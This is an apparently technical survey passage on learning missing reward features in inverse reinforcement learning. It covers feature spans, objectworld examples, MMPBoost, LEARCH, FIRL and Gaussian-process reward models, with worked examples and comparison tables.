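# Constructing or learning missing reward features during inverse reinforcement learning

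## What it means for a reward feature to be missing

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it. IRL matters because good rewards are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example. A driver competently weighs following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane, without being able to state the weights. Recording how someone drives is much easier than specifying those weights.

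Most IRL methods still require the designer to supply a list of features, which are functions that map a state of the world to a number. The algorithm then learns only how much weight each feature has in the reward. If the demonstrator cares about something these features cannot express, no choice of weights is right, and the list needs more features. Features can be missing for quite different reasons, and how much an algorithm can recover depends on the reason.

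### Rewards as weighted sums

The agent's world is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), a reward r(s), and a discount factor γ ∈ [0, 1). T(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and γ makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ)]. In the classical setting, an IRL algorithm receives every part of the decision process except the reward. It also receives demonstrations, which are trajectories of states and actions from an expert whose behaviour is assumed to be optimal or nearly so.

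With k features φ₁, …, φₖ, the standard assumption is that

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where the designer supplies φ and the algorithm looks for w. Because the sum is linear, the value of a policy splits up in the same way. Abbeel and Ng defined the feature expectations of a policy as μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)], the discounted amount of each feature that the policy accumulates on average, so that its value is simply w·μ(π). If a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then its value lies within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1. The learner can therefore perform as well as the expert without knowing what the weights are, and Abbeel and Ng were explicit that their algorithm may never recover the true reward. The argument does need the true reward to be a weighted sum of the listed features.

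Many policies share the same feature expectations, so matching them does not settle which policy to choose. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a probability model that much of the later work took over. In a world without randomness, the model gives a trajectory ζ the probability

P(ζ|w) = exp(w·f_ζ) / Z(w),

where f_ζ is the total of each feature along the trajectory and Z(w) adds up the numerator over all trajectories. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and likelihood grows exponentially with reward. Learning means finding the weights under which the demonstrations are most probable, and the gradient of the log-likelihood has a simple form: the average feature totals in the demonstrations minus the totals that the model expects under the current weights. The search stops when the two agree. Only listed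 features enter that difference. A quantity absent from the list has no pull on the weights, however strongly the expert cares about it, except through listed features that happen to vary along with it.

When actions have random outcomes, the same idea can be applied one action at a time. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) uses P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where Q(s,a) is the reward in s plus the discounted expected value of V at the next state, and V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). The log-likelihood of the data is the sum of Q − V over all observed steps. This version does not require r to be linear, so it also suits methods that drop the weighted sum.

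Weights that fit the demonstrations are rarely unique. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. More generally, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, two different rewards may have the same optimal policy, and then no observation of that policy can distinguish them. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed this ambiguity among the field's primary challenges. A missing feature is a different problem, because no weights on the available features give the right reward. Adding the feature tends to increase the ambiguity, since a longer list of features allows more rewards that fit. A learner may also have the right feature but lack the demonstrations needed to determine its weight. Such an underspecified feature can produce much the same bad behaviour as a missing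 one, but further demonstrations can fix it.

### Outside the feature span

The feature span is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights can produce. A feature is missing when the true reward depends on a function of the state that lies outside this span. Abbeel and Ng allowed for this by writing the true reward as w·φ(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the part of the reward the features don't capture. They stated that the learner then does worse than the expert by an amount at most proportional to the largest value of |ε(s)|. This guarantee is reassuring when ε(s) is small, but it is of little use when the features omit something the person cares about a great deal.

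*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) bounds how much true reward a learner can lose when it is missing features. The true reward is linear in a full set of features, with a weight vector of length 1, and the learner sees only a linear image of those features, such as a subset. The learner therefore can't detect differences between policies' feature expectations in directions that the linear map sends to zero. The paper defines the teaching risk ρ as the length of the true weight vector's projection onto those directions. If the learner matches the expert perfectly in the features it sees, the gap in true value is at most ρ times the distance between the two policies' full feature expectations.

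Haug and colleagues' smallest example is a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that observes only whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal expert moves quickly to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells. A policy that moves quickly to the left-hand end and alternates between the two worst cells has the same expectations for the one feature the learner observes, so imitating optimal demonstrations may still produce disastrous behavior. Because the middle cell has zero reward, the teaching risk is 1, its maximum; letting the learner also observe the rightmost cell would reduce it to about 0.77. More demonstrations would not change the risk. An expert who knows what the learner cannot observe can improve the worst case by deliberately demonstrating a mediocre policy that moves back and forth between the third and fourth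 cells, but Haug and colleagues concluded that demonstrations alone cannot give reasonable guarantees and that the teacher must also supply features.

Which features a learner needs, and whether anyone can supply them, depends on where the missing information is. In the mildest case, the information is already in the feature values φ(s), but the true reward is a nonlinear function g(φ(s)) rather than a weighted sum. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Choi and Kim remarked that the true reward is hardly ever linear in atomic features, the simple indicators that a domain expert can list. They distinguished these from composite features, which an algorithm builds from atomic ones by logical conjunction. When the reward is nonlinear in the existing features, the learner needs a richer way to combine them and enough demonstrations to choose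 among the combinations, but no new measurements of the world.

The problem is harder when the reward depends on an unmeasured quantity, which is something in the raw state (the full recorded description of the situation before any features are computed) that no listed feature captures. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The recorded state contains 27 position coordinates for the joints and nearby objects, along with the orientation of the robot's hand. Suppose the designer listed the cup's height above the table and its tilt as features, but the user wants the cup kept away from a laptop. Two states can then have the same height and tilt but deserve different rewards, because the cup is above the laptop in only one of them. No function of height and tilt can give the two states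 different rewards, whether it is a weighted sum or a neural network. Bobu and colleagues state more generally that a finite feature set limits which rewards can be learned, however powerful the model that combines the features.

The record includes the laptop's coordinates, so a learner with access to the raw state can in principle construct the missing distance feature. But the raw state alone doesn't show which function to construct. Demonstrations can show this if they are numerous and varied enough. A single demonstration is not enough, because a person who steers the cup around the laptop could just as well prefer upright cups or curved paths. A person can also teach or name the feature directly.

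The last possibility is that the information was never recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors assign treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, who have high blood pressure, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Conventional IRL might conclude that treatment B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. The data are equally consistent with every doctor having acted well on information the dataset lacks. Which explanation to prefer depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors.

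A learner cannot reconstruct an unrecorded quantity from the recorded states. If two patients have identical records but different blood pressures, and blood pressure was not recorded, any function of those records gives them the same reward, whether it is a composite feature or a neural network. Another recorded variable may track blood pressure, but a learner can rely on it only while the correlation holds. Benac and colleagues therefore estimated the smallest perturbation under which the experts' actions would look optimal, rather than trying to reconstruct the missing values. This indicates how much may be missing, but not what it is. The solution is to record more, for example with the extra sensors on an autonomous vehicle that Haug and colleagues mention. Whether a quantity is unmeasured or unrecorded therefore depends on what the log contains, not on the nature of the preference.

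### Objectworld and a reward that no weights fit

Much of the early work on constructing features used a test bed called objectworld, which Levine and colleagues described in 2011. It is a square grid, 32 cells by 32 in the main experiments, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. Each action has a 30 per cent chance of sending the agent in a different random direction. Objects lie at random places on the grid, each with an inner and an outer colour. The supplied features give the distance from the agent to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, either as a number or as yes-or-no indicators of whether the distance is less than d. With two colours on a 32-by-32 grid, there are 128 such indicators. The true reward depends on only two of the distances. It is positive where the agent is both within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative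 elsewhere within 3 cells of outer colour 1, and zero everywhere else. The inner colours and any other outer colours do not affect the reward and serve as distractors.

Choi and Kim simplified the objects to one colour each and fixed the distances and rewards. Let A stand for "closer than 3 to colour 1" and B for "closer than 2 to colour 2". The reward is 1 where A and B both hold, −2 where A holds without B, and 0 otherwise. If a learner's only features are A and B, each worth 1 when true and 0 when false, the cells with A alone force the weight on A to be −2. The cells with both then force the weight on B to be 3, since −2 + 3 = 1. A cell with B alone therefore receives 3, but its true reward is 0.

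Fitting the weighted sum as closely as possible still gives the wrong ranking. If the four possible cases count equally and there is no constant term, the weights with the smallest squared error are −1 on A and 1 on B. With these weights, the case with B alone scores higher than the case the agent should like best.

| Case | True reward | −2 on A, 3 on B | −1 on A, 1 on B (least squares) | −2 on A, 3 on "A and B" |
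|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A without B | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| B without A | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the composite feature "A and B" to the list solves the problem exactly, with weights of −2 on A, 0 on B and 3 on the new feature. Without that feature, in any weighted sum of A and B, with or without a constant, gaining B is worth the same whether or not A holds. In the true reward, gaining B is worth 3 when A holds and 0 when it does not, and stretching or shifting the reward cannot make those two values equal. In this example, Abbeel and Ng's leftover term has a magnitude of at least 1 in at least one of the four cases, whatever the weights on A and B. That error is at least as large as the value of the best cell on the grid.

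All of this illustrates the feature span and is not the output of an IRL algorithm. An IRL algorithm has no access to reward values. It fits the expert's behaviour, so its weights would depend on the layout of the grid and on which cells the expert visited.

The same grid can illustrate the harder deficiencies. If the designer leaves out every feature that concerns colour 2 but the log records the objects' positions and colours, the distance to colour 2 is unmeasured. If the log omits the colours, that distance is unrecorded, and a learner sees an expert who approaches some objects and avoids others for no visible reason.

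### Measures of success

Comparing the learned weights with the true ones is of little use when different rewards produce the same behaviour. Comparing policies state by state is not much better, as Arora and Doshi observed, because a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin a task while barely changing the count of matching actions. Most of the objectworld experiments therefore report the expected value difference. The experimenter computes the optimal policy for the learned reward, measures how much true reward it collects, and subtracts that from what the optimal policy for the true reward collects. Choi and Kim averaged the difference over all starting states:

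EVD = (1/|S|) Σₛ [V*(s) − V^π̂(s)],

with both values computed under the true reward and π̂ the policy that is optimal for the learned one. Zero is a perfect score. Take an agent on an empty cell that can step without risk of slipping onto a cell with A and B on one side or a cell with B alone on the other, and stay there. Under the least-squares weights it chooses B alone and earns nothing, where the other cell would have paid 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9 the loss from that starting cell is 9. The size of the number depends on the reward scale and the discount factor, so values from different experiments are not comparable unless both agree.

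Some robotics studies measure the reward directly. Stretching a reward by a positive factor or shifting it by a constant leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues first rescaled each reward to run from 0 to 1 over a test set of 10,000 states, sampled uniformly from those the arm can reach. They then took the mean squared error against the true reward. This measure has the advantage of covering states far from any demonstration, but it can make a learned reward look better than it is. On the four cases of the table, the least-squares weights have a normalised error of only about 0.10, yet they give the wrong case the highest reward. Bobu and colleagues also took the trajectories that each learned reward induces and divided their true reward by that of the best trajectories.

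All of these measures require the true reward, which nobody has for a real person. The remaining option is to fit the reward to some of the recorded behaviour and measure how probable the held-out trajectories are under it. Ziebart and colleagues tested their model this way on GPS traces of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 withheld trips, it reached an average log probability of −6.85 per path, against −7.91 for an earlier model that assigned probabilities action by action, which makes the typical path nearly three times as probable. Both models described roads and turns by the same 22 features, so the comparison ranks the models but doesn't show whether the drivers also cared about something outside those features.

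A good score in the training environment is weak evidence that the learner found the right feature. In an objectworld where every object of colour 2 lies right next to an object of colour 1, any cell closer than 2 to colour 2 is also closer than 3 to colour 1, so B never occurs without A. The weights −2 for A and 3 for B then reproduce the true reward on every cell without any composite feature. The expected value difference is zero, and no number of demonstrations in this layout would reveal a fault. If one object of colour 2 is moved to an empty corner, the learned reward for the cells around it is 3, the highest on the grid, although their true reward is 0.

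Transfer tests are designed to catch this. They apply the learned reward to new environments with the same features but different layouts, and compute the expected value difference there. Levine and colleagues used four additional random environments for each one they trained on, and Choi and Kim used ten. Training and transfer scores can differ considerably. On a simulated highway where the driver should go fast except near police vehicles, the nonlinear method of Levine and colleagues was only modestly better than its predecessors on the training road with yes-or-no features, but far better on new roads. They inferred that the older methods had learned a serviceable reward in terms of the wrong features. The new layouts usually come from the same random generator as the old one, so transfer tests can't detect a stand-in feature that tracks the right one in everything the generator produces.

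## Boosted and tree-built features, 2006 to 2010

An early remedy for missing features came from robot navigation. A robot crossing rough ground needs a cost for every patch of terrain, and engineers worked hard to find measurements that would add up to sensible costs. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, instead had the learning algorithm build new features from the supplied ones whenever its planned path disagreed with the expert's. In 2010, another algorithm, FIRL, built features for inverse reinforcement learning on grids and simulated roads. Both algorithms use decision trees, which sort states through a series of tests on the supplied features. They differ mainly in the data they fit the trees to, and this difference matters a great deal when most of the supplied features are irrelevant.

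### Adding a classifier where the planner goes wrong

The 2006 algorithm, MMPBoost, extends maximum margin planning (MMP), which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced the same year in *Maximum Margin Planning*. MMP works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the best path between two points is the one with the lowest total cost. It looks for weights that make the expert's path cheaper than every alternative, by a margin that grows as the alternative strays further from the expert's path. For one demonstrated path ξ, it minimises

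J(w) = Σ_{s∈ξ} w·φ(s) − min_ζ Σ_{s∈ζ} [w·φ(s) − ℓ(s)] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Here ζ ranges over all paths between the same endpoints, and ℓ(s) is 0 for states on the expert's path and 1 for all others. Subtracting ℓ(s) lowers the cost of every state off the expert's path, so the expert's path must have a lower original cost than the alternatives by a clear margin. The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, the algorithm could create any margin by multiplying all the weights by a large number.

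Apart from that last term, the gradient of J is the feature totals along the expert's path minus those along the planner's discounted path. Maximum entropy IRL uses almost the same difference, but averages over paths instead of using the single lowest-cost one, so MMP is no better at handling a quantity missing from φ.

Each round of MMPBoost fits the weights on the current features and runs the planner on the discounted costs. If the features cannot express what the expert was responding to, the planner's path will usually differ from the expert's. The algorithm then trains a classifier to separate the feature vectors along the planner's path, labeled +1, from those along the expert's path, labeled −1. Because the classifier needs only the supplied feature values as input, it applies to every cell of every map, and its output becomes a new feature. The next round fits a weight for this feature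 along with the others. A positive weight raises the cost of places that resemble the planner's mistake and lowers it for places that resemble the expert's choices.

The A-and-B example shows how this can extend the feature span. Suppose that the planner's path runs through cells with A alone and cells with B alone, while the expert's runs through cells with both and cells with neither. No single test separates the two paths, but a tree that tests A and then B does. Its output is +1 where exactly one of the two holds and −1 elsewhere. Weights of −0.5 on A, 1.5 on B and −0.75 on the new feature then give rewards of 1.75 for cells with both, −1.25 for A alone, 0.75 for B alone and 0.75 for neither. These are the true rewards of 1, −2, 0 and 0 plus a harmless constant of 0.75, so the new feature extends the span as far as "A and B" would.

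Ratliff and colleagues tested MMPBoost on paths that a person had drawn over aerial photographs. The base features at each pixel were its grey level, five blurred versions of the image and a constant. The best cost map that MMP found as a linear combination of these features was almost uniform, so its planner drew straight lines. MMPBoost, using regression trees with ten leaves each, came much closer to the human paths on a region it had not trained on. Its first new feature was largely a road detector, although nobody had given it a road feature. MMPBoost also did better than a version of MMP that had additional features designed by engineers for the imagery.

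Ratliff and colleagues also applied MMPBoost to a large off-road robot, which an experienced operator drove by remote control for several kilometres. They cut the log into 301 examples, each covering the 10 metres around the vehicle. They started with the feature maps from the robot's existing cost system, which engineers had tuned in the field for weeks, and used MMPBoost to add more features. After a few rounds, the average loss on the examples was well below that of the engineered system. In one example, the engineered system would have left a narrow path to take a short cut through dense woods.

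The operator generally worked from behind or beside the robot and relied on eyesight and knowledge of the site, so the log lacked some of the information that guided the operator. Boosting could not restore that information. Ratliff and colleagues approximated it by using a separate global plan to give the local planner the cost of reaching the goal from each point on the edge of its map.

### LEARCH and the cost function as a whole

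MMPBoost's choice of classifier labels looks like a sensible heuristic, but it follows from a more general argument. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009), in *Learning to Search*, set out that argument in full and used it to derive a family of algorithms called LEARCH. They treated the entire cost function c as the thing to adjust, rather than a list of weights. Without the penalty on the weights, the objective for one demonstration becomes

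J[c] = Σ_{s∈ξ} c(φ(s)) − min_ζ Σ_{s∈ζ} [c(φ(s)) − ℓ(s)].

The functional gradient of J gives the effect of changing c at each point in feature space. Raising the cost at a feature vector on the expert's path increases J, and raising it at one on the planner's path decreases J. Everywhere else the gradient is zero. A correction confined to those points would be useless on new terrain, so the algorithm picks the function h from some simple class, such as small trees, that agrees best with the suggested changes:

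h* = argmax_h Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ h(xⱼ).

The xⱼ are the feature vectors that either path visits, αⱼ is the number of visits, and yⱼ is +1 for the planner's path and −1 for the expert's. If h can only take the values +1 and −1, this is a weighted classification problem with the same labels as MMPBoost. Each new feature is thus a gradient descent step in a space of functions.

Planners such as A*, a standard shortest-path search, need positive costs. The 2006 algorithm enforced this by refitting the linear model inside every round. LEARCH instead adds each h to the logarithm of the cost, so that after T steps c = exp(α₁h₁ + … + α_T h_T), which is always positive. Ratliff and colleagues reported that LEARCH was simpler, converged faster and tended to reach better solutions than their earlier feature-building method.

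One of their experiments casts some doubt on how much MMPBoost had needed new features. They returned to aerial photographs, used only blurred grey levels as features, and restricted h to linear functions, so the learned cost was exp(w·φ(s)) with no new features. MMP again defaulted to the shortest path, but the exponential version reproduced the expert's behaviour well on a held-out region within six iterations. Ratliff and colleagues attributed the difference to the exponential's greater dynamic range, which lets the same features give some terrain a cost many times higher than the rest. This suggests that the weighted sum failed on this task at least partly because its cost had the wrong overall shape, rather than because it lacked a concept such as "road".

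LEARCH can still build features for harder cases, though Ratliff and colleagues suggested doing so sparingly. The algorithm takes linear steps until they stop helping, fits one nonlinear function to the remaining gradient, and adds that function to the feature list. Later linear steps can adjust its weight. This limits how much nonlinearity enters the final cost function and keeps most evaluations fast enough for a robot to compute while driving. The field tests of LEARCH covered hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving through natural terrain.

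Demonstrations that no cost function can explain caused a different problem. In one of Ratliff and colleagues' examples, a person's path across uniform grass stays very far from some obstacles. Every patch of grass has nearly the same features, so a more direct path always costs less. Because the person's path is longer than the planner's, the gradient keeps lowering the cost of grass, which can spoil what the algorithm has learned from other demonstrations. Ratliff and colleagues therefore scaled the two paths' visit counts to the same total, so that their contributions to the gradient cancel when the paths cross identical terrain.

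They treated such paths mainly as human imprecision, though they acknowledged that a limited set of features can also make a person's preferred path impossible to reproduce. Someone who wants to stay far from obstacles for its own sake would draw the same path. Scaling the counts limits the damage in either case, but it also discards the mismatch that might have revealed a missing distance feature.

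### FIRL: an optimisation step and a fitting step

The cost function that LEARCH returns may be a sum of many small functions, none of which has to correspond to anything the expert cares about. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) aimed for features that a person could read. Their algorithm, FIRL, takes a decision process without its reward, traces of an optimal policy, and a large collection of integer-valued atomic features called component features. It returns a reward and a set of composite features, each a logical conjunction of tests on the component features. In one of their examples, speeding matters to a driver when police are near, which a reward with separate terms for "speeding" and "police nearby" cannot express.

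FIRL starts with no features and alternates between two steps. The optimisation step searches for a reward r, with a separate value for every state, that makes the demonstrated actions optimal and lies as close as possible to the span of the current features. In outline, it chooses r and a value function V to minimise

Σₛ [r(s) − r̂(s)]²,

where r̂ is the closest reward to r within the current span, subject to three sets of constraints:

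- V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every demonstrated state and action;
- V(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) + ε for every other action in a demonstrated state;
- V(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every action in the remaining states.

The small margin ε rules out the reward that is zero everywhere, which would otherwise satisfy the constraints. The constraints are linear in r and V and the objective is a sum of squares, so this is a quadratic program, which can be solved efficiently. The last set of constraints lets V exceed the true optimal value in states the expert never visited. This is harmless when actions have no randomness, because each demonstrated step leads only to the next demonstrated state. When an action has random outcomes, an inflated value in an unvisited state can make the expert's action look better than it is.

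In the first round the feature list is empty, so r̂ is zero and the program returns the smallest reward that explains the demonstrations. In later rounds, the features are the leaves of a decision tree. Every state falls into exactly one leaf, so r̂(s) is the average of r over the leaf that contains s. In effect, the program then returns the reward that varies least within the current leaves while still explaining the expert's behaviour.

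The fitting step then grows a regression tree to represent r, splitting the states into groups with similar values by testing one atomic feature at a time. The new tree divides old features further where the program had to vary the reward within them, and merges neighbouring old features that ended up with the same reward. Each leaf becomes a composite feature, equal to 1 for states that reach that leaf and 0 for the rest. The optimisation step then runs again with the new list of features.

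### One round on the A-and-B example

A small example has eight cells, one for each combination of A, B and C, where C is an irrelevant indicator such as closeness to one of objectworld's inner colours. An earlier round has left three features: "A", "C without A" and "neither A nor C". The first is too coarse and needs to be split, while the other two differ only in C and can be merged.

In each demonstration, the expert chooses between two cells and stays in the chosen one. The expert always prefers a cell with both A and B to a cell without A, and a cell without A to a cell with only A. Suppose the preferred cell's reward must be higher by a margin of at least 1 per step.

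Any reward that satisfies the demonstrations must then be at least 2 higher in the cells with both A and B than in the cells with A alone, because the rewards of the cells without A lie between them. The current feature "A" groups these four cells together, so some squared error is unavoidable. The error is smallest when the gap is exactly 2, which requires all the cells without A to have the same reward, whether or not C holds. The program therefore has a single solution, up to a constant.

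| Cells | Current feature | Reward from the program | Average over current feature | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 1 | 0 | A and B |
| A without B | A | −1 | 0 | A without B |
| C without A | C without A | 0 | 0 | not A |
| Neither A nor C | neither A nor C | 0 | 0 | not A |

All of the error is in the feature "A", where the rewards of four cells each differ from their average by 1. A tree that tests A first, and then B only where A holds, removes this error with three leaves. It doesn't test C, so the two old features that depended on C merge into "not A". In the next round, the same reward is in the span of the new features, so the error is zero.

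The feature list now includes the composite "A and B". The learned reward for A alone is −1 instead of the true −2, because the demonstrations show only the order of the cases and the margin sets their spacing. A driver using this reward could therefore still choose wrongly when weighing a brief stretch of A alone against a later gain. Demonstrations of that trade-off would determine the missing weight without another feature.

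The order of the tests also affects the number of features. A tree that grows from the root by always taking the split that most reduces squared error would split on B first here, because that halves the error from 4 to 2, while splitting on A alone leaves it at 4. The finished tree would have four leaves. Its reward would be just as accurate, but it would have one more feature than it needs, because "B without A" and "neither A nor B" would be separate leaves with the same reward.

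### The highway comparison

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two kinds of expert. The "lawful" driver goes fast but does not speed in the right-hand lane, while the "outlaw" driver goes fast except near police cars. Both rules are conjunctions, and many of the atomic features are irrelevant to both rules.

In a supplementary comparison, Levine and colleagues tested FIRL against MMP, Abbeel and Ng's method and three variants of MMPBoost. The standard variant started with all the atomic features. The other two were meant to add feature selection to boosting, so they started with a single feature and could add the rest only through the trees. MMPBoost (S) started with the indicator for driving at speed 1, and MMPBoost (L) with the indicator for the middle lane. All three variants used trees of depth 5, with 8 rounds for the standard variant and 16 for the others.

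Misprediction is the percentage of actions on which the learned policy and the expert disagree. Feature-expectation distance measures how far the learned policy's feature expectations are from the expert's.

| Method | Lawful: misprediction | Distance | Average speed | Outlaw: misprediction | Distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
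| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost (L) | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

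FIRL and the boosted methods have similar misprediction rates, and FIRL disagrees with the expert on more than a fifth of actions. The distance between the learned and expert feature expectations is more informative. For the lawful driver, this distance is about three and a half times as large for MMPBoost (S) as for FIRL. Standard MMPBoost is no better than plain MMP, and the drivers they produce both slow down to speed 1 after a short distance.

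Average speed alone would be a misleading measure of MMPBoost (S). It matches the lawful expert's speed to three decimal places, but in the videos its lawful policy sometimes speeds in the right-hand lane and its outlaw policy often speeds near police cars. It learned to drive fast without learning the exceptions, which were the only part of either rule that needed a composite feature. Levine and colleagues also helped it by choosing the speed-1 indicator as its starting feature, because the other algorithms wrongly drove at that speed and they expected this choice to give the best results.

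Their explanation is that MMPBoost can construct features but has no mechanism for selecting them. Its classifiers compare only two paths, the expert's and the planner's, and with many distractors, some are likely to separate the two by chance. Suppose the paths differ in three cells each, and a distractor is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in every cell. It then separates the paths perfectly with probability 1/32, so about four of 128 independent distractors would do so by chance. The comparison gives a classifier no basis for choosing the relevant feature over these. Withholding features at the start, as in the S and L variants, does not change the comparison. FIRL's program assigns a reward to every state at once, so a new feature has to be useful across the whole state space.

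This diagnosis is convincing for the highway, where many indicators are irrelevant. It applies less to the terrain problems for which Ratliff and colleagues designed MMPBoost, where there were few base features or engineers had already selected them. FIRL's designers also ran the comparison themselves, on a task whose rules have exactly the form that FIRL constructs, and they did not include LEARCH. Ratliff and colleagues pointed out that exponentiated updates to a list of weights work well even with many irrelevant features. But LEARCH applies these updates to the costs at individual points in feature space, not to feature weights. Sparsity in those costs means that a few kinds of terrain have very high costs, which doesn't prevent a tree from testing an irrelevant measurement.

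### The limits of a single tree

FIRL needs to know the transition probabilities and to list every state, with a reward and a value for each. This is feasible on a grid or a simulated road but not for a robot arm with dozens of continuous coordinates. FIRL also assumes that the demonstrations are optimal. If the expert once turns left by mistake where turning right is better, the constraints require a reward under which turning left is optimal, and the tree may then add a feature to fit the mistake. LEARCH tolerates such errors because its objective penalises demonstrations that look suboptimal rather than ruling them out. In 2011, Levine and colleagues moved to a probabilistic method that accepts suboptimal demonstrations.

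A single tree is also an awkward way to represent preferences that add up. If a driver has three independent concerns, such as speed, lane and following distance, each with three levels, the reward can be a sum of three trees with three leaves each. A single tree generally needs a leaf for each of the 27 combinations. Each leaf then contains fewer states, so there is less evidence for its reward, and a deeper tree has more opportunities to split on a distractor. With a sum, the reward for a combination the expert never encountered could still be inferred from the others, which isn't possible when that combination has its own leaf. Boosting handles such preferences better because it adds trees together. Choi and Kim later kept the logical conjunctions but let the reward be a weighted sum of them.

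FIRL's atomic features also have to be discrete, so the designer must choose the thresholds in advance. If the list contains "closer than 2" and "closer than 3" but the person cares about a distance of 2.5, no conjunction will express the preference exactly. Finer thresholds can approximate the preference more closely, but they also add irrelevant features to the list. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) describes a method without this restriction, which automatically selects relevant state features in high-dimensional continuous control problems and builds a compact, readable reward from them.

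A list of readable conjunctions makes it easier to reuse a reward in a new environment. Levine and colleagues claimed that FIRL's features transfer to any environment in which the component features are well defined. Dependence on those components also limits what the algorithm can learn. Suppose the designer omits every indicator for colour 2 from the list of objectworld components. The optimisation step can still find a reward that explains the expert, because it assigns each state its own value. But the tree cannot represent that reward at any depth, because cells that differ only in their distance to colour 2 always share a leaf. Unless another indicator happens to track colour 2 on the training grid, the error remains within those leaves in every round. FIRL cannot use that error to construct a new measurement, even if the log contains the position of every object.

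## Gaussian-process and kernel rewards, from 2011

FIRL turned the supplied features into a readable list of logical combinations, but it needed discrete features and an expert who made no mistakes. Levine and colleagues' next algorithm, Gaussian Process Inverse Reinforcement Learning (GPIRL, 2011), drops the list and learns the reward as a nonlinear function of the features. It also estimates how much each feature matters. The designer still has to supply the right features, but doesn't need to know how they combine.

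### Rewards that vary together

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) uses one for rewards, so the rewards of any finite set of states have a joint normal distribution. Before any demonstrations, the expected reward is zero in every state, so the distribution depends only on the covariance between the rewards of each pair of states. A function called a kernel computes this covariance from the states' features. Evidence of a large reward in one state makes a large reward more likely in states with which it has a high covariance, and doesn't change the estimate for states with which it has zero covariance.

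GPIRL's basic kernel is

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = β exp(−½ Σₘ λₘ (xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ)²),

where xᵢₘ is the value of feature m in state i. The parameter β is the variance of the reward at a single state, and λₘ is the relevance weight of feature m. Suppose β is 1 and two features have relevance weights of 4 and 0. Two states that are one unit apart in the first feature, and equal in the second, have covariance exp(−½ × 4 × 1²) = e⁻², or about 0.14. Two states that differ only in the second feature have covariance 1, however large the difference, and so they must have the same reward. (These figures leave out a small noise term.)

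Given rewards u₁, …, uₙ at n reference states, the most likely reward at any other state s is the posterior mean

r(s) = α₁k(x_s, x₁) + … + αₙk(x_s, xₙ), with α = K⁻¹u,

where K is the matrix of covariances between the reference states. This is still a weighted sum, but its ingredients are new features. Each one is a bump that peaks at a reference state and fades as the relevant features change. Other kernels give other ingredients, and *Kernel-Based Function Approximation for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the general result that a kernel corresponds to a possibly infinite list of features with a linear weight on each.

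The A-and-B example shows how a Gaussian process differs from a weighted sum of the original features. With relevance weights of 4 on both indicators and three reference cases set to their true rewards (1 for A and B together, −2 for A alone, and 0 for neither), the posterior mean for B alone is about 0.17. The true value is 0, and the weighted sum of A and B that fits the same three cases predicts 3. The Gaussian process is closer partly by luck, because its predictions fall back towards zero when it has little evidence, and the true value here happens to be zero. If the expert strongly disliked B alone but never had occasion to show it, the prediction would still be about 0.17.

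### Learning rewards and relevance weights together

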